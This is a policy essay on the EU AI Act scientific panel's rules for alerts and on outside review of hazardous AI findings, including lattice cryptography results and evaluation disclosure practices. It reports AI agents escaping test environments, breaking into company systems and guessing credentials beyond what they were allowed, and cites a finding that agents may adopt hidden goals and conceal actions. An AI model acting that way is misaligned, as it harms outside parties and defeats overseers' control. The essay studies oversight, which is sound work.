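6. The rapporteur and the two contributors read them through a secure system for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how they will stay confidential.

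The other 57 members have no right to see the documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so even if all three readers support it, at least 28 must come from members who have not seen the documents.

The regulation does not explain how the panel members who have read a company's documents are to persuade the others. An alert must describe the relevant facts and give reasons, and members presumably read the draft before they vote. Quoting the documents in the draft would pass on information that Article 17 restricts to three people, but without that information most of the panel would have to rely on the readers' account.

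The American bird flu case shows how much could depend on who the readers are. All 18 voting members of the US biosecurity board read Fouchier's paper before they split 12 to 6. If three members chosen at random had read it for the whole board, and each had reached the same view as they actually did, there would have been about a one-in-four chance (200 of the 816 possible trios) that at least two of them came from the minority, and the board could then have given the opposite advice.

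For the AI panel, the Commission picks the readers after consulting the chair. It must consider their expertise, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns, but does not have to choose people who disagree. A chair who expected a dispute could ask for a known skeptic among the contributors.

There are good reasons for the restriction. The panel's members hold 37 nationalities and have other employers, and a company could reasonably worry about sending its security records to all of them. Even the Future of Life Institute, which wanted much more openness, accepted that only the rapporteur and contributors should have access, and asked just that they get enough time. A mistake would also have smaller consequences than in a vote on a fine, because an alert requires only a suspicion and the AI Office can then examine the evidence itself.

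The rules also make it easier for members to work on what the AI Office has asked for than on their own concerns. Under Article 7, members may start preparing an alert at any time. But only an appointed rapporteur has the right to request documents, and the regulation does not guarantee that the Commission will appoint one for an alert that members start themselves. Under Article 9, the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who suspected a danger that the AI Office had overlooked might therefore have to investigate it unpaid and from public sources.

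If at least three members ask, the chair can also have the secretariat organize a hearing with outside parties. The secretariat would have to publish the conclusions. A company is unlikely to reveal its secrets at a hearing, but what it or an independent tester said there would give all 60 members some shared evidence before a vote.

### What happens to an alert

The panel sends its alert through a secure online system, which must also let it correct or withdraw the alert. Under Article 19, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers against the company or close the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay the start by asking for more information. The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff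 in July.

The AI Office does not have to explain why it closes an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, before it acts on an alert, but it does not have to inform the Board when it closes one. A closed alert could therefore remain unknown outside the AI Office and the panel.

Article 12 does not mention alerts, so whether the public would ever see one depends on how the article is interpreted. It requires the secretariat to publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides in its tasks under Article 68 of the Act. Warning the AI Office about risks is one of those tasks, and an alert must include reasons, so a lawyer could argue that an alert is an opinion and that the secretariat must publish it with any secrets removed.

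The rest of the regulation makes that reading unlikely. It deals with alerts in a separate chapter and never calls them opinions, and its rule on hearings lists alerts separately from the Article 68 tasks. The Future of Life Institute also proposed adding alerts to the list in Article 12, and the Commission did not add them, though the drafters may have thought that "opinions" already covered alerts. The most natural reading is still that the secretariat may publish an alert, subject to the confidentiality rules, but does not have to.

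| Step | Who decides | What the secretariat must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion or recommendation | The panel | The text, apart from protected information |
| Hearing with outside parties | The chair, if three members ask | Participants and conclusions |
| Request for a company's documents | 20 members, then the AI Office | Nothing |
| Qualified alert | 31 members | Nothing, on the most natural reading |
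| Response to an alert | The AI Office | Nothing |

The public might learn of an alert in other ways. If the Commission fined a company or restricted its model, people would probably ask what had prompted the case. A journalist who suspected that an alert existed could request it under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents, but that law lets the Commission refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation. Neither route would necessarily reveal the vote count or the arguments of members who voted no.

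### The panel's first six months

The panel began work during a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. On September 18, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

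In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures but did not publicly name the companies. On October 9, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology. The Commission's page on the panel lists the meeting's subjects as models escaping human control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

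In Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview from the same day, Virkkunen said that the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle and can deal with such incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was uncertain whether the Act applied to a model that escapes while its maker is still testing it. The panel's opinion would be useful because the answer depends partly on technical facts, such as how far a model under test can affect people outside the company.

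After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU had been affected, and what they had since changed in their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report by the news service Rapporteur that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject on October 9, so the question may have come from its members, but the Commission has not identified which questions did.

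The panel may not be entitled to see the answers. Article 17 gives the panel access to information that the Commission requested because the panel formally asked it to, with the backing of 20 members. The note describes a less formal process, in which the AI Office made the requests and the panel added questions. The AI Office can presumably still consult members about the replies, but it would choose whom to consult and how much to show them.

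The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on November 23. Two days later, the Commission published a note of a few paragraphs about it. In the morning, the AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. In the afternoon, members discussed what work to begin on subjects including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

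Outsiders can learn from the note what the panel discussed and, in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly what it wanted to know. The note does not describe any member's argument or any disagreement, and it does not identify the enforcement actions. SAGE's minutes, for all their faults, recorded conclusions. The panel may have had few to record, since its meetings so far seem to have been mostly about planning.

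The apparent absence of published rules of procedure is harder to excuse, since Article 8 requires their publication and they would settle many of the questions about voting. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on November 5, links to the members' biographies and declarations but does not mention rules of procedure. Perhaps the panel had not adopted them yet. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, researchers and civil society and was appointed at the same time, adopted its rules on November 16, Uuk reports.

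Neither the page nor the November note mentions an alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel has not sent one, because the Commission has no clear duty to announce alerts.

Another panel dealt with the same events in public. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, and on September 21, 2026, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes its conclusions. The obvious lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's. The UN panel's conclusions are public, but the EU panel's views on the incident, which it considered 18 days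 later, are not.

The UN panel has an easier job in this respect because it does not enforce a law and was writing about an incident that was already public. The EU panel may have to judge an unreleased model from a company's private records, and its opinion could help start a case against that company.

### Whether to publish alerts

The Future of Life Institute argued that publication would let other researchers check the panel's assessments and build on them. It said scrutiny would also encourage the panel to base its alerts on evidence and would assure companies that the alerts were not arbitrary. The institute added that many businesses build products on a few general-purpose models and would want to know if one of those models might soon face stricter rules.

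Publication would also put pressure on the AI Office, which is perhaps the best reason for it. The AI Office can close an alert in two weeks without giving reasons. Its decisions may be politically awkward because the most capable models come from the United States, and Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU is trying to win American support for a global agreement on AI. If the AI Office dropped an alert about an American company, outsiders could not tell whether it had found the evidence weak or the timing inconvenient. British ministers had the same protection from scrutiny while SAGE's advice was secret.

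In November, several European nonprofits wrote to EU leaders asking the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about themselves. If the panel had already given the same advice, the nonprofits could have cited it.

The main argument against publishing alerts is fairness to the company. An alert is based on a suspicion, and the regulation does not give the company a chance to respond before the panel votes. A public alert could drive away customers and lower the company's share price, even if the AI Office closed the case two weeks later. An advisory body would then, in effect, have punished the company on evidence that most of its members had not read.

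Members might also become reluctant to vote for alerts. An expert who would privately tell the AI Office about a concern might want much firmer proof before accusing a large company in public. If publicity worked as it seems to have at the Fed, published alerts might be fewer but better argued. The better arguments would not make up for the lost alerts if some of those were correct, because the AI Office can easily discard a weak alert but cannot respond to one it never receives.

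Some alerts would be dangerous to publish. If a model already on the market would help people break into computer systems, announcing this would tell criminals which model to use before the AI Office could restrict it. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Removing technical details would not help much, since the model's name and the type of risk are enough to tip off criminals. The danger is smaller if the model is still inside the company, because criminals would have to steal it first.

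The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing alerts without naming the model or the company, along with a summary of what the AI Office decided. This would avoid an official accusation, but readers might still identify the company from the description of the risk, because few companies make models powerful enough to prompt an alert. The Commission did not name the 30 or more companies it questioned in August, but it named OpenAI and Anthropic in November, after both had disclosed their incidents.

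The arguments against publication mostly weaken with time. Once the AI Office has closed an alert without acting on it, it has no investigation to protect, and the public has the most reason to ask whether that decision was right. The secretariat could then publish the alert without the company's name, together with the vote count, any dissents and the AI Office's reasons, and hold back only what was still dangerous or commercially secret. If the AI Office did act, publication could wait until the case was over. Members would know from the start that their reasons would eventually be published, which might make some of them more cautious, but a company would not face a public accusation while the AI Office was still deciding.

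The Commission could also publish how many alerts it receives each year and how many it closes. These figures would reveal almost nothing about any company, especially if they covered several alerts, and would show whether the AI Office was routinely setting the panel's warnings aside.

The panel could try to write such provisions into its rules of procedure without waiting for a new regulation, since Article 18 allows it to add more specific procedures for alerts. Thirty-one members would have to vote for them, and the secretariat would have to agree. The provisions would expose how the AI Office handles alerts, and the Office, which helps run the secretariat, could refuse.

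## Outside review of hazardous AI findings in 2026

A week before the EU's panel first met in person, the AI company Anthropic gave a group of cryptographers some unpublished mathematical results that one of its unreleased models had found. No law required the review, and no government ran it. Two days after the group published its assessment, US agencies announced that AI companies had reported other discoveries, which remain secret. Outsiders can check the experts' conclusions about Anthropic's results, but they have almost no information about the other discoveries.

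### What the model found

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very slow to solve without the key. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued replacement standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

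Anthropic published four papers on November 30. One describes a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of lattice systems, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A computer has checked the proofs, but that check does not show what the results mean for people who use the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) took up that question.

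CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day. Leaving out smaller factors, it gives the cost of the new attack as

cost ≈ n^(p(k) · log n)

Here *n* is the size of each block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks, and *p(k)* is a polynomial in *k*. The cost grows slowly with *n*. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the simplest cost of this form, n^(log₂ n), rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas a cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the blocks larger would therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

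The real standards keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. The group also estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest versions, vastly more than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. It expected improvements to the attack soon but did not know whether they would ever threaten the standards.

### Who reviewed it, and on what terms

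According to Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, founded the group to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academics. His account appears in Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's article. Drake is not on the group's list of members, so his account is weaker evidence than the group's own.

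Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, first made the group public on November 29 and said it was independent of the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the group's website did not explain how it would choose incidents, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. Like Independent SAGE, the group appointed itself, but it had early access to the evidence, which Independent SAGE lacked.

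CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities in the United States and Europe, and a few also have company affiliations, including IBM and the venture capital firm a16z. Its website has no declarations of interest and does not mention funding. At least one possible interest is easy to find, since Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design the schemes behind both standards under review. Excluding him would have deprived the group of one of the people who understand the schemes best, and the FDA's drug committees have faced the same problem. A short declaration would have let readers take his role into account.

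Anthropic shared its results on November 16 with "several of us", the group wrote, without naming them. Drake said the package contained about 26 results and that Anthropic distributed it after a meeting of around 20 lattice specialists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A Chinese newspaper report, 科技日报's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), dates a closed meeting at MIT to November 17, a day after the group says it received the results. On either account, the reviewers had about two weeks for their review. The group did not publish the terms of access, so readers don't know whether members signed confidentiality agreements or whether Anthropic saw the assessment before its release.

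The group used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the number of operations it would need. By Drake's account, Anthropic's own estimate fell from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ operations to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ shortly before publication. The attack is still hopelessly impractical, but such a large drop supports the group's decision to call its assessment "initial".

### Reasons without a vote

The group explained its reasoning well enough for a specialist to follow the cost estimate, see which systems the attack does not affect and find the main uncertainty. It did not publish a vote, a dissent or a list of the members who endorsed the text. In 2012, the US biosecurity board disclosed more about its members' disagreement over the bird flu papers.

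The omission matters less here, because the papers are public and any cryptographer can dispute the group's reading of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, predicted in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written hours before the release, that the field would have to fall back on less structured lattices, which need larger keys. The group, by contrast, advised organizations to keep adopting the current standards at the highest security level they can support, and asked NIST to prioritize standardizing alternatives based on different mathematics.

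In a much briefer statement on December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, but gave no reasons for its confidence. The volunteers gave more information on this question than NIST, the body responsible for the standards.

### Two weeks of rumors

Drake said Anthropic had planned to publish on November 25, then moved the date to November 27 because of Thanksgiving, and then to November 30. Meanwhile, rumors spread that an AI company had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency announced on the morning of the release that it was reviewing such claims.

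Drake blamed accidental leaks. He thought that too many people knew the secret and that they should have used an encrypted messaging app instead of Slack. Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, accidentally gave away the paper's title. He posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a string of characters that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text. Another user, Michael DeBono, had AI models guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash.

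Since the attack posed no near-term danger, Aaronson could not see why Anthropic did not release the paper once the rumors began. One reason to wait was that the papers could then appear alongside an expert assessment, which probably prevented some of the panic that a bare announcement would have caused. But confidentiality was meant to keep the release orderly, and by the last weekend it had failed to do so. A better plan would have set a condition in advance for publishing early, such as a leak of the subject.

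Anthropic may have had a further difficulty, because people wanted to hear that their encryption was safe, and by then the company may already have known that some of it had a weakness.

### The discoveries that outsiders cannot assess

On December 2, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

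Outsiders could not be sure that the discovery was separate from the lattice papers until the next day, when Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published research. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

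On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

The companies had good reason to withhold the methods, since millions of systems still depend on the affected cryptography. They gave no reason for withholding the timelines, and a good one is harder to see. Dates might help a rival judge how quickly a strong model can find such a weakness. They would also show how long the companies and the government knew about it before warning anyone, which the public has a legitimate interest in learning.

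Without official details, people studied the advice for clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critical account by a privacy and security researcher, describes several attempts. One well-known engineer guessed at the discovery from the algorithms that the NSA flagged in its guidance. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the most common systems were affected. These guesses may be right, but the people making them cannot prove it, and those who know the details are not free to correct them.

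Soghoian's main worry is that organizations cannot tell which systems to replace first if they do not know what is broken, and that a rushed replacement can itself take important services offline. He also points out that the experts who could explain the problem are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and would risk being cut off from the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. Bringing outside experts into a secret can therefore leave fewer of them in the public debate.

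Public timetables offer a little indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, while the British agency has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are more worried or can simply move faster than a hospital or a power grid.

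Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. He thinks the US government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers favors secrecy and probably does not cover flaws in the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help make these decisions. Before the American announcement, the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily had asked how to keep AI from becoming one country's secret weapon for breaking other countries' codes. Even a careful review by American agencies and their allies will not reassure readers in Beijing.

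### What evaluators publish and what they withhold

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale whenever a company or government tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. The results and materials of these tests are called evaluation evidence. Companies publish part of it in the system card that accompanies a new model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, publishes some of its findings.

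| Part of the evidence | Usual practice | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Published | Hold the company to its conclusion |
| Threshold for concern | Usually published, sometimes loosely worded | Notice if the company moves it |
| Type of test | Published | Judge whether it fits the danger |
| Score | Often published | Compare models and see how close the call was |
| Test items | Usually withheld | Check that the questions were relevant and hard enough |
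| Successful prompts | Usually withheld | Repeat the result |
| Working methods | Withheld | Confirm that the ability is real |

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 shows how much the published parts can reveal. In one trial, people without training in biology had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The card leaves out the plans but gives the average scores, which were 25 percent for those with only the internet and 63 percent for those who also had the model with its safeguards removed. The company concluded that it could not rule out the need for its stricter protections, and applied them.

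The model appears to have multiplied people's scores by about 2.5, but Anthropic also published a standard error of 13 percentage points for each group. If the true score without the model were one standard error lower, at 12 percent, the multiple would be more than five. If it were one standard error higher, at 38 percent, the multiple would be about 1.7. The trial was too small to show whether the help was modest or very large, and readers can make that criticism without seeing any dangerous detail.

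The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the safeguards of two models without naming them. The institute's testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Leaving out the names avoided directing attackers to the weaker model, but customers could not use the comparison to choose a model and the public could not tell which company had done badly.

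Companies may withhold test questions for two reasons, and they often don't make clear which one applies. Some questions, or their answers, would teach a reader something harmful. Others are harmless, but once public they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model would then score well without having the ability being tested. The second reason no longer applies once the evaluators retire the test. A company could then publish the harmless questions, and critics could judge their quality.

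### How a low score can mislead

A high score is hard to get by accident, because the model must do the task. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers wrote poor prompts, gave it too little time or did not connect it to the right tools. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which. The company has a stake in how the score is interpreted, because a low score usually makes a model easier to release.

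Anthropic reported finding no improvement in conventional attacks on the mainstream lattice systems, and CIRG's cryptographers treated the company's results on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" that those lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the model searched, so the group urged AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

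This would be a good rule for biological and cyber tests too. A company could state how many hours its testers worked, how much computing power it used and whether it removed the model's safeguards first. These details would help an attacker very little and would make a verdict of "no serious risk" much easier to judge. If a company withholds even these, citing safety, outsiders have reason to suspect that it is protecting itself.

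Companies can also benefit from secrecy by exaggerating danger. A hint that a model is too dangerous to describe may impress investors and customers, who can't check it. The British agency confirmed that the recent weaknesses in cryptography were real, but most claims in a system card have no such confirmation.

### Reviewers who promise secrecy

The most direct remedy is to show the withheld evidence to outside experts who have security clearance or a signed confidentiality agreement. The lattice review suggests this can work quickly. Within two weeks, the experts had checked what the results meant, improved on the cost estimate and written advice that ordinary organizations could follow.

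The arrangement also has weaknesses. Anthropic decided which results to share and when, and the public learned nothing about the terms. If a company chooses its reviewers and can stop inviting them, even honest reviewers have a reason to be gentle. A public body or a professional society could choose the reviewers instead. The agreement could also guarantee each reviewer the right to say publicly that she disagrees with the published verdict, without giving her reasons if they would be dangerous to publish.

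A larger review panel is more likely to include someone who objects to the company's verdict, but it is also more likely to leak. Suppose each reader has a 2 percent chance of leaking something. The chance of at least one leak is about 35 percent with 21 readers and about 10 percent with five. Suppose also that a third of the experts in the field would object to the verdict, the same share as objected to one of the bird flu papers. Five readers picked at random would include at least one objector 87 percent of the time, so a larger panel would add little. If only a tenth of the experts would object, five readers would include an objector just 41 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for 21 readers. A small panel will therefore often miss an unusual objection, which is a reason to choose at least one member for holding an unpopular view.

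### Public summaries with confidential annexes

Evaluators can also split a report in two. The public part gives the verdict, the threshold, the type of test, the score and the effort, and a confidential annex holds the questions, prompts and methods. Reviewers who have read both then certify that the public part accurately reflects the annex. This resembles removing the methods from the bird flu papers, except that only a short list of reviewers needs the annex, so evaluators can avoid the problem of distributing it abroad.

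Confidential annexes tend to grow because authors never get in trouble for leaving something out of the public part. One check would be to publish a list of the categories of material in the annex, with the reason for withholding each category and a date for reconsidering it. A reviewer could then object that a particular item was withheld only because it was embarrassing.

Outsiders may also fear that a company will rewrite the annex after something goes wrong. Hoskinson's hashing method would help, if done properly. The company would add a long random string to the annex, publish the hash of the two together and reveal the string to any later inquiry, which could then confirm that the text had not changed. The random string would prevent the kind of guessing that exposed the paper's title. Reviewers would still have to establish that the original annex was honest, because the hash cannot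 show that.

A confidential annex cannot help when publishing the conclusion is itself hazardous, as it would be if officials named the affected cryptography. Conclusions from biological tests are usually less revealing, because officials can report that a model helps novices without disclosing the information it gives them.

### Release after a fix

Software researchers have long reported a flaw to the product's maker first and published it once it is repaired. Anthropic followed this practice in the summer of 2026 with HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. Anthropic reported that its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. According to the newsletter of the security company Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the public release with them. The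 designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the announcement. The public received a full account, and nobody was harmed because no one had yet deployed HAWK.

The unpublished weaknesses are a much harder case. Fixing them means replacing encryption across the internet, which will take years, although the British agency estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic. Even a complete replacement would not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If officials waited until the last old system was gone to disclose the weaknesses, the public would have lost most of its chance to judge whether they had acted fast enough. The agencies could at least commit to a date for reviewing the secrecy and publish the timelines well before the methods.

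Publishing after a fix works well for ordinary software flaws that a model finds during a cyber test, provided that users install the fix. It works worst for biology. A company can block a prompt that got past its own safeguards, but the same prompt may work on a competitor's model or on one whose weights people have already downloaded, which nobody can recall. There is no fix for the biological knowledge itself, so an evaluator who promises to publish such findings "after the fix" may never be able to do so safely.
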